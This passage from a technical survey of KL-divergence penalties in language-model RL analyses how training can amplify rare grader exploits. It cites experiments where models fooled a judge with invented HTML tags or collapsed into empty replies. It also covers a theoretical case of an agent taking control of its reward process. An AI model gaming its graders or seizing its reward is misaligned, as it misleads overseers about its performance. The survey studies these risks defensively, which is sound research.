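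The reference policy determines the base rate in every formula. If an exploit has a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the pretrained model and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises it to 10⁻³, then at β = 0.1 its probability can reach at most 2.2% with the pretrained model as the reference and 96% with the SFT model. The pretrained model is the safer choice against exploits learned from supervised data. But using it as the reference also penalizes everything useful that SFT taught, such as following instructions and using the required answer format, because these were also rare before SFT.

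A few training setups measure the KL from the policy that generated the current batch. The GRPO runs in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) did this, with β = 0.04, because the models trained from scratch and had no earlier model to use as a reference. Without the penalty, training collapsed when reward came only at the end of an episode. The penalty made it safer to reuse each batch but, like clipping, did not limit the policy's total change over training.

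The reference can also be a moving average of the policy, with its weights moved a small fraction α of the way toward the policy's after each step. If each update closes the same fraction of the gap in a behavior's log-odds, and the policy stays at its penalized optimum, the reference's log-odds rise by αΔ/β per step. The odds then grow by a factor of exp(Δ/β) every 1/α steps. With α = 0.001, a run of 5,000 steps allows about as much amplification as five separate runs, each starting from the result of the last.

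### What reference resets do to the ceiling

A reference reset replaces the reference with the current policy. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every stage multiplies the odds of the behavior by exp(Δ/β), and the result becomes the next stage's base rate. After m stages,

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × exp(mΔ/β)

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) states the equivalent result that m stages have the same optimum as a single run with penalty strength β/m. At β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 1, one stage multiplies the odds by 7.4 and five stages by 22,000. The table gives figures for an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁴.

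| Stages at β = 0.5 | Exploit's ceiling | KL from current reference (nats) | KL from original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 23% | 0.24 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.47 | 5.7 |

The divergence from the current reference never exceeds half a nat, so a developer who logs only this divergence could miss the change. Keeping the exploit to 1% over five stages would require a β of about 1.1, five times the value needed for a single stage.

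DeepSeek replaced the reference every 400 steps when training R1-Zero, which divided the 10,400-step run into 26 stages. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that the updates were meant to balance exploration against stability. With β at 0.001, almost any rewarded behavior would take over at the optimum of even a single stage, so the resets removed little protection. Over 26 stages, limiting an exploit with an initial probability of 10⁻⁴ to 1% would require a β of 5.6.

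ProRL, a 2025 method for long reasoning runs, resets the reference policy when the reward stops improving. Ackermann and colleagues say its developers added the resets to keep the KL term from dominating the reward. Liu and colleagues report that ProRL used the k2 estimator as a loss.

*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a similar schedule for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in eight consecutive runs at β = 0.0001. The team reset the reference and the optimizer when validation scores fell or stopped rising, rather than at fixed intervals. Scores fell at the end of the first run and improved again after a reset, and two more resets came during the sixth and seventh runs. The third run ended when the model began repeating its answers without stopping, so the team added a penalty for responses that did not end properly. Resetting the reference at that point without such a correction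 would have made the repetition part of the new reference.

Resetting the reference policy can improve a model even though it raises the limit on how much training can amplify rare behaviors. Ackermann and colleagues trained four models to summarize Reddit posts, using one reward model for training and a stronger one as the judge. With resets, the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model against reference summaries rose from 62% to 78%. Two other models also improved, and the fourth stayed about the same. Lowering β with a fixed reference did not match this result, although both methods should have the same optimum.

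They attribute the improvement to the path that training takes. After the reward levels off within a stage, the policy settles where small changes in its weights affect the reward less and the reward model is more accurate. This evidence concerns errors in a learned reward model and doesn't show that resets are safe when a rare exploit reliably passes a test suite. An exploit that has reached 1% by the time of a reset can reach at most 99.6% in the next stage at β = 0.1, so the search for exploits should happen before each reset.

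### What to log during a run

The basic measurement to log is the KL divergence from both the current reference and the original one, summed over whole responses, in nats. Measuring divergence from the original requires keeping a frozen copy of that model and scoring at least a sample of responses with it. Either k1 or k3 is suitable for logging, whichever estimator the training code uses for the gradient. The log should also record each reset of the reference, since the ceiling on amplification depends on the number of resets.

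Code that uses k1 as a loss can log the true KL divergence without restraining it, so a correct KL curve does not prove that the penalty works. A short test before the run can detect this problem. The developer starts from a checkpoint that has already moved away from the reference, sets all rewards to zero and trains for a while with the penalty on. If the penalty works, the divergence should fall. In a similar test by Tang and Munos on a small artificial problem, the divergence rose with k1 as a loss. The test does not show which divergence the code penalizes, and k3 as a loss passes it, so the developer has to check that separately.

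Averages over a batch can hide a rare behavior. Suppose the probability of an exploit on some prompt has risen from 0.01% to 1%, which gives a true divergence of 0.036 nats. About 85% of groups of 16 responses contain no exploit, and k1 averages −0.01 in those groups. A group with one exploit averages 0.28. Combining measurements for each prompt over many steps therefore helps, as does saving the accepted responses with the largest log-ratios for someone to read. These are the responses whose probability has risen most, so they may reveal an exploit that nobody thought to search for. Long responses can also accumulate several nats from harmless changes in style, so a large log-ratio is not enough to identify an exploit.

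To interpret β, the developer needs the raw rewards, the pass rate on each prompt and the standard deviation used for normalization. *Scaling Up RL* also monitored entropy (a measure of how varied the model's outputs are), response length and scores on held-out problems to decide when to intervene.

The size of the gradient may give a further warning. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math with a larger Qwen model as the judge. Without regularization, the model learned to raise the judge's scores with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, while its true accuracy fell. The gradient norm rose as this began. They caution that the gradient norm can mislead if a flawed reward stays high over a broad range of outputs. An exploit that makes every test pass regardless of the rest of the program could have this property.

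## Rare behaviors that a KL limit fails to hold, and stricter limits

Even a correctly implemented KL penalty can permit very bad behavior at a modest KL divergence. The reference policy may assign some probability to behavior that the people it imitates would never show, and RL can amplify that behavior. The reward for a few responses may also be so large that a policy gains a lot by producing them only slightly more often. Researchers have proposed stricter limits for such cases, each with its own drawbacks.

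### A reference that imitates people imperfectly

Developers measure a model's distance from a reference policy trained to predict the writing of people whose behavior they trust, because they cannot measure the model's distance from the people themselves. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what can go wrong with this substitute.

Suppose that the programmers in the training data never exploit a grader, but the reference policy does so once in 10,000 responses. Supervised training minimizes KL(programmers || reference), and the exploit adds only 0.0001 nats, so removing it would barely lower the loss. If RL then raises the exploit's share to one half, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 3.91 nats, but its divergence from the programmers is infinite because they never use the exploit. KL divergence does not obey the triangle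 inequality, so a policy can be close to the reference without being close to the programmers the reference was trained to imitate.

Cohen and colleagues argue that such errors are most likely for simple behaviors in unfamiliar situations. A careful predictor has no data on what people do in those situations, so it must assign some probability to their doing something simple.

Their main theorem makes this precise for an idealized predictor based on Solomonoff induction. The predictor assigns a weight to every program that could be generating the demonstrators' actions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which then rises or falls according to how well the program predicts the actions seen so far.

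An event may be unprecedented, such as the first opportunity to email the White House. For every program that predicts the demonstrators, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then switches to a strategy with nearly the highest possible reward. Both programs fit the history before the event equally well. The variant only needs extra code to recognize the event, compute the reward and search for a strategy. If this code takes L bits, the variant has at least 2⁻ᴸ times the weight of the original.

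After the event, the predictor therefore gives the high-reward strategy a probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ, however well the demonstrators behaved. An RL agent can adopt the strategy permanently with a total KL divergence of at most L × ln 2, or about 0.69L nats. In the odds rule, the theorem sets a minimum base rate for simple strategies. This is dangerous if the reward is imperfect and the surest way to maximize it is, for example, to take control of the process that assigns it.

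More training data hardly helps, because the bound does not depend on the amount of data. As data accumulates, the simplest events stop being new, and those that have not yet occurred take more code to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the code length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

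No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a language model is at best a rough approximation of it. The theorem shows that the agent's extra code counts against the KL budget only once, however long the agent acts. It does not show that the KL budgets of ordinary training runs are too large. A budget of 20 nats covers 29 bits of extra code, and a search procedure would take far more than that in any ordinary programming language.

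### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. An RL agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, higher for more positive replies. The agent maximized its total reward over a 256-token episode.

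A constant penalty per token did not work well. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers instead designed a policy network that could not exceed a given KL budget, and they gradually raised the budget during training. They trained three agents with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

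The agents learned to give empty replies. When the teacher says nothing, the base model tends to make the student silent too, and an empty student reply earns 0.5 because its sentiment is neutral. Short exchanges also leave room for more of them, and so for more rewards. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of the budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model also predicted silence, so further empty replies added little KL. This agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more exchanges. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of its budget on becoming silent and succeeded only some of the time.

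In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent 82.3% of the time.

According to Cohen and colleagues, silence was probably more likely under the base model than it is in real conversations. A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always show a behavior with a base rate of 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. This estimate is rough because the 10-nat agent was not always silent. If it had been silent in half of its episodes, the budget would allow a base rate as low as 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

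The experiment supports the claim that RL can switch a predictive model into a simple, unhelpful pattern within a small KL budget. It does not test the theorem's requirement that high-reward strategies are generally simple, because silence is simple regardless of its reward and happened to score well with this classifier.

### Why the total matters more than the average per token

Cohen and colleagues also ran longer episodes with the same total KL budgets. Although this lowered the average KL per token, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20 nats, since more of each conversation came after the switch to silence. The researchers conclude that developers should think in terms of total KL divergence.

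This matters for reasoning models because their responses can be very long. A KL allowance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, which is enough to raise a strategy's probability from 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to 1.

### Rewards with heavy tails

A KL limit can also fail because of how the reward is distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if rewards under the reference policy have a heavy tail, then for any average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy achieves that reward within that limit. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than every decaying exponential function of t. Power laws have heavy tails, while normal distributions have light ones.

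To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all responses with rewards above it to c/t, where c is a constant. Leave the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. Each of the favored responses earns more than t, so together they raise the average reward by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / (original probability of exceeding t)]

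With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises. If the share of favored responses falls a little more slowly than 1/t, the average reward also grows without limit.

The paper illustrates this with rewards that follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a mean of zero and a tail that falls as 1/t³. The policy raises the probability that the reward exceeds t to 1/t^0.8. The formulas give these values for three thresholds.

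| Threshold t | Original probability of exceeding t | New probability | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.16 | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.004 | 6.0 | 0.056 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001 | 15 | 0.0024 |

In the last row, the policy differs from the reference in only 1 of every 10,000 responses, but those responses account for all of the gain in reward. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model and true quality has a light tail, average quality stays close to that of the reference. The exponential formula for the penalized optimum also fails here because its normalizing sum Z is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum.

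With light-tailed rewards, a limit on KL limits the average reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. The paper describes a case in which errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only among mediocre responses, so selecting for high reward mostly finds mediocre responses with large errors.

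Kwa and his co-authors tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to classify.

The researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that 1% of the time produced the best sequence they found would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.026 in reward, far less than other policies could gain at the same KL divergence. These results suggest that the reward has light tails, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

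A pass/fail grader's rewards are bounded, so they cannot have a heavy tail, and the argument does not apply to the exploit in the running example. It could apply to open-ended rewards, such as a trading agent's profit. Clipping the reward would remove the tail, but training would no longer penalize a catastrophic loss more than a large one.

RL would also have to find the extreme responses. A run of 5.3 million rollouts would have about a 1 in 170 million chance of sampling any response above the highest threshold in the table, unless training first made such responses more likely. Kwa and his co-authors think training would be more likely to increase the reward and the KL divergence together than to find one of these low-KL policies.

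### Chi-squared divergence on the running example

KL divergence is lenient toward rare behaviors because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

chi-squared(policy || reference) = average of [policy(response) / reference(response)] − 1

The chi-squared divergence is the average, over the policy's own samples, of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, minus one. If there are only two outcomes, and the exploit has probability p under the reference and q under the policy, the divergence is (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)). The table compares several measures for an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁴. Its ratio column gives q/p. Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of responses.

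| Exploit's share after training | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Probability ratio | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.036 | 0.98 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 3.91 | 2,499 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 9.21 | 9,999 | 10,000 | 1.00 |

If the base rate were 10⁻⁶, a share of one half would correspond to a KL divergence of 6.2 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000. For the same share, a base rate 100 times lower adds only 2.3 nats to the KL but multiplies the chi-squared divergence by 100.

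With a chi-squared penalty of strength β, the ceiling is

q = p + p(1 − p) × Δ/(2β)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. For a rare behavior, the probability can rise by a factor of about 1 + Δ/(2β), compared with exp(Δ/β) under a KL penalty. At β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁴ reaches 0.06% instead of 69%.

Comparing the two penalties at the same β unfairly favors chi-squared, because it also restrains useful learning more. A fairer comparison sets each penalty just low enough for a desired skill to reach 90%, as the earlier calculation did for KL. The exploit's ceiling is again for prompts where only the exploit earns the reward.

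| Skill the model has to learn | Exploit's ceiling with a KL penalty | With a chi-squared penalty | With a cap on the probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 90% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| From 0.1% to 90% | 47% | 9% | 9% |

A chi-squared limit still does better because it keeps the exploit's maximum probability roughly proportional to its base rate. But like a KL limit, it preserves the ratio between correct solutions and exploits that earn the same reward, so exploits would still make up 99% of accepted responses on the hard programming task from earlier.

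Chi-squared is also hard to apply to long responses. Suppose the distribution for each of 1,000 tokens shifts slightly and independently, with a KL of 0.005 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 per token. Over the whole response, the KL adds up to about 5 nats, but chi-squared compounds to about 21,000. The penalty could therefore be larger for harmless changes in style than for a short exploit that has become common.

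### Tests of chi-squared penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, used the chi-squared divergence to keep a model from exploiting errors in a learned reward. A reward model trained on the reference policy's responses gets few examples of what that policy rarely writes. Huang and colleagues prove that this divergence bounds how much less accurate the reward model can be on another policy's responses.

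They illustrate the problem with four possible responses. In one version, the reference gives a probability of one half to a safe response worth 0.5, 1 in 20,000 to each of two risky responses, and the remainder, just under one half, to a worthless response. One risky response is worth 1 and the other 0, but neither appears in the training data, so the reward model may swap their values. If it does, the policy with a KL penalty at β = 0.054 gives the bad response half the time. Combining KL with chi-squared at the same β reduces this to about 0.05%. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 would also work fairly well here, limiting the bad response to 1.5%. However, the researchers construct a more elaborate case in which no value of β works well.

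Their method changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by the logarithm of its probability ratio, and the new method adds the ratio itself to that logarithm. This corresponds to a penalty on the sum of the KL and chi-squared divergences. The KL term is needed because chi-squared alone can reduce a response's probability to zero, which invalidates the derivation.

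In preliminary tests, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare the results with baseline summaries.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate with chi-squared | Win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The method maintained performance much better when β was small or training was long. But at the same β, it also kept the model closer to the reference, so part of the difference comes from a stronger penalty. The methods had nearly the same win rate at their best settings. The main benefit was that a wider range of settings worked. If β is too high, the model learns too little from correct rewards.

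Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a chi-squared penalty for online RL. They assume that the measured reward has a correlation r with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior. Measuring each reward in standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in measured reward − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)]

Suppose the reference solves a problem half the time and exploits the grader once in 10,000 attempts. The correlation between passing the grader and actually solving the problem is then 0.9998. A policy that always solves the problem and one that always exploits the grader have the same measured reward. The bound guarantees that the solving policy gains at least 0.98 standard deviations in true reward, but it allows the exploiting policy to lose 1.00, and that policy's actual loss is almost exactly that large.

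Setting the penalty with the formula requires estimating r, and the estimate depends on exploits that a developer may have missed. If a sample contains no exploits, the measured and true rewards agree on every response, so the estimate of r is 1 and the formula gives a penalty of zero. The guarantee is also weak on tasks where the grader's scores already correlate poorly with the true reward, such as the hard programming task, where r is only about 0.1.

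Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, including language-model training in which a larger reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one the measured reward. In the language-model training, the median true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared, 16.81 with KL, 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 without a penalty. The 0.13 difference between chi-squared and KL is smaller than the standard deviation across random seeds with KL (0.27). The score for each penalty is from its best strength, which a developer could not identify without knowing the true reward.

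In the other four environments, penalizing differences in the situations the policies reach often helped more than penalizing only differences in their choices in each situation. In a simulation of insulin treatment, for example, giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the individual decisions but can lead to dangerous glucose levels. A KL penalty on actions alone did not improve on the reference policy there, whereas penalties on the states and actions reached raised the true reward from about −73,000 to −49,000 with KL and −48,000 with chi-squared.

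The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Comparing the situations reached also requires training a second network to distinguish the policy's behavior from the reference's, because the divergence has no direct formula.

### Capping the probability ratio

A simpler limit caps the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. With a cap of 100, an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁴ can reach at most 1%, and one with a base rate of 10⁻⁶ at most 0.01%, whatever their rewards. The cap also keeps the KL divergence below ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A KL limit of 4.6 nats alone would let the more common exploit reach 57%.

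Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers, which satisfy a cap of this kind. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. If it uses the top 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely. Its expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of the base distribution, even for kinds the designer did not think of. Taylor proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies with such a guarantee.

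Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap. The chance that a given response appears among n samples is at most n times its base rate, so choosing the best of 100 samples cannot make any response more than 100 times as likely.

A cap limits rare skills as strictly as rare exploits. With a cap of 100, the model cannot reach 90% on a task that the reference policy solves less than 0.9% of the time. The cap also applies to each decision separately, so if an agent makes two decisions in sequence, each with a cap of 100, a two-step plan can become 10,000 times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and depend strongly on the choice of base distribution.

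Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee holds when the measured reward can greatly overestimate an action's value but can underestimate it only by a limited amount. If there is no limit on the underestimate, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple game environments with misleading rewards, training them to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They did better than ordinary RL in all three, but a quantilizer clearly beat imitating the full set of demonstrations in only one, a hopping robot. In the other two, a car on a hill and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey points out that the theoretical guarantee did not strictly apply, because the quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations and could only approximate the intended distribution.

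### Why total variation does worse

Total variation is a poor choice because it doesn't account for how rare a behavior was. Raising an exploit's probability from 10⁻⁴ to one half gives a total variation from the reference of about 0.50, and so does raising it from zero. Limiting total variation to 0.1 allows any exploit to reach a probability of at least 10%, even one the reference would never produce, for which a KL penalty would be infinite.

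Replacing the cap on total variation with a penalty does not help. On prompts where only the exploit passes, expected reward and total variation from the reference policy both rise linearly with the exploit's share of responses, so the best policy either leaves the exploit at its base rate or uses it every time.

Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that if the limit is on the policy's total variation distance from the reference, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted policy. When the reward is flawed, these may be the actions that the limit was supposed to prevent.

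### A pessimistic reference policy

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy instead of the divergence. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many models of the demonstrator. Their pessimistic imitator uses only the most credible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

Suppose three equally credible models give an exploit probabilities of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. Their average is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a ceiling of 45% when β = 0.1 and the reward gap is 1. Using the lowest probability instead gives a ceiling of about 0.2%, if the models largely agree about everything else.

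If the true demonstrator is among the credible models, the pessimistic reference never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the reference is therefore also within that budget of the demonstrator. An action the demonstrator would never take has zero probability under the reference, so no finite budget permits it.

When the models disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with probability equal to the remainder. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the probability of asking eventually goes to zero, but until then people have to be available to answer. They also accept that keeping a system close to human behavior may limit how far it can surpass human performance.

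The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build this reference at the scale of a language model. The exact version is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested an approximation. A developer could approximate it by taking the lowest probability that any model in an ensemble assigns, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophic outcomes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. Models trained on the same data may all give too much probability to the same exploit. The method also assumes that the demonstrators never exploit graders, which is doubtful for code collected from the internet.

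### Regularizing the gradient instead

Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's weights. They reason that an exploit often depends on details, so its reward is a sharp peak that disappears after a small change. Penalizing large gradients steers training toward flatter regions, as reference resets seem to do.

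Each update calculates the gradient, moves the weights slightly in its direction and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients gives the correction. In the math experiments, this lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Since generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, the training step became about 1% longer.

They compared the method with a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models in two sets of tests. The first used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, and measured how often GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the model's answers to reference answers. The second measured true accuracy on grade-school math after training with either a rule-based reward or a language model as the judge.

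| Test and model size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Math with rule-based reward, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Math with rule-based reward, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Math with model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Math with model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

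Gradient regularization helps most where the judge is easy to fool. With a rule-based reward, which is harder to exploit, it still helped by keeping the model from concentrating on easy gains. On the hardest fifth of a set of competition problems, an unregularized model's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With gradient regularization, accuracy reached 16.2%.

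These results do not show that the method holds back rare behaviors, and it does not limit how frequent they can become. In the simplest model of the running example, a single weight controls the exploit's probability q, and the gradient of the average reward is proportional to q(1 − q), which is zero both when the policy never exploits the grader and when it always does. A policy that always exploits the grader therefore has the highest reward and no penalty, however strong the regularization. The penalty can only make it harder for training to reach that policy.

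The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly between similar responses. These assumptions fit a gradual property like writing style better than code, where changing one character can make a correct program fail. The method could favor an exploit that passes every test over a correct solution, because the exploit's reward may change less when the response is slightly altered.

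## Keeping, weakening or dropping the penalty in reasoning RL

If an exploit has a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and the reward gap is 1, a β of about 0.11 limits it to half of all responses, and a β of about 0.22 limits it to 1%. Published recipes for reasoning models use values about a hundred times smaller or drop the penalty altogether. Their developers mostly wanted higher accuracy and lower cost, and they measured accuracy and stability but not rare behaviors.

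### What published recipes do

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes training with a KL coefficient β of 0.001. Three recipes published that March used no KL penalty. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO and a reward of 1 for each correct answer in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. *DAPO* (2025) adapts GRPO to long reasoning, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dr. GRPO.

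Later projects that dropped the penalty include *Absolute Zero* (2025), which trains a model by self-play; *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long outputs; *Magistral* (2025), the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral; and *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family. Others kept a KL term, including *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which follows DeepSeek's recipe on a range of base models, and *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025).

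| Recipe | Date | β | Stated reason or observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | 0.001, with a new reference every 400 steps | Balances exploration and stability |
| Hu and colleagues (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | March 2025 | 0 | A penalty slows training, uses compute and needs tuning |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | 0 | Long reasoning can move far from the initial model, so the restriction is unnecessary |
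| Liu, Chen and colleagues (Dr. GRPO) | March 2025 | 0 | A rule-based grader stays accurate as the policy moves; saves memory and compute |
| *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning* | April 2025 | Small but positive, such as 0.0001 | Prevents training collapse |
| *Magistral* | June 2025 | 0 | The policy moves far anyway, and the reference copy costs compute |
| *UloRL* | July 2025 | 0 | Follows DAPO |
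| *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA) | 2025 | 0.0001, with resets | Scores improved again after a reset |
| *Olmo 3* | December 2025 | 0 | Divergence from the reference grew gradually during training |

Practice was still mixed in 2026. The August 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes GRPO with clipping and a KL term as widely used. The grade-school math experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* used a β of 0.001. According to *ARMOR* (2026), reasoning recipes that keep the penalty often put it in the loss rather than the reward, where it would discourage long responses. With the usual k3 estimator, a penalty in the loss also limits rare exploits much more loosely. Closed laboratories mostly do not disclose whether they use a KL penalty or how strong it is.

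### What a β of 0.001 permits

The odds rule gives the ceiling for each of these values. The table assumes a reward gap of 1, a fixed reference, the correct gradient and a prompt where only the exploit passes.

| β | Base rate at which the ceiling is one half | Penalty for always using an exploit with p = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.092 |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 0.0092 |
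| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | 0.00092 |
| 0 | Anything above zero | 0 |

A probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ is about that of a specific 1,000-token text in which the model gives each token a probability of 37%. No training run would sample a behavior that rare unless earlier updates had made it far more likely. Lowering β from 0.001 to zero therefore raises the ceiling only for behaviors too rare for training to sample. DeepSeek also put the k3 estimate in the loss, and for that penalty the earlier formula gives a ceiling of 99.9% at any base rate.

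Other terms in a typical reward are much larger than the KL penalty. Mistral gave Magistral a bonus of 0.1 for reasoning in the user's language and deducted up to 0.1 for responses near the length limit. At β = 0.001, a policy that always used the exploit in the table would lose less than 0.01 to the KL penalty.

Dropping the penalty removes a way to break ties between policies that always pass. As Dymetman points out, the filtered model scores highest among them under any sufficiently small positive β. But its advantage is slight. On the easy programming task from earlier, with β = 0.001, its advantage over a policy that always exploits is worth only 0.0062 in reward, as much as one extra failure in 160 responses. Sampling noise or the effects of shared weights could easily outweigh it.

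### Checked answers and learned rewards

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that a program that checks answers, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves from the reference policy, so the penalty isn't needed to keep the reward accurate.

An experiment with a small model supports this for exact graders. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to combine three or four numbers into a target value. They used PPO without a KL penalty, with rewards from either an exact arithmetic check or a reward model. With the exact check, accuracy kept rising, even on combinations of puzzle size and target absent from training. With the reward model, accuracy rose for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, as the policy moved to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

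The reward model was already weak on unfamiliar puzzles before RL began. When Zhang and colleagues selected the best of 20 responses to such puzzles, accuracy was 26.9% using the exact check and 12.7% using the reward model. A KL penalty did not solve the problem during training, because a strong one kept the model from learning and a weak one let its performance drop.

One proposal is to restrict the policy to the tokens that the reference considers most likely at each step. This would stop an exploit that needs a very unlikely token, but not one made up of tokens that are each likely. Such an exploit can still be rare as a whole, since 13 successive tokens with a probability of 50% each have a joint probability of about 1 in 8,000.

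The penalty's effect on larger models also depends on the grader. In the math experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, a KL penalty greatly raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model when another model judged the answers, but hardly changed it when the reward was rule-based.

DeepSeek limited how long it trained R1 on learned rewards instead of relying on its weak KL penalty. The second RL stage kept most of the first stage's settings and lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

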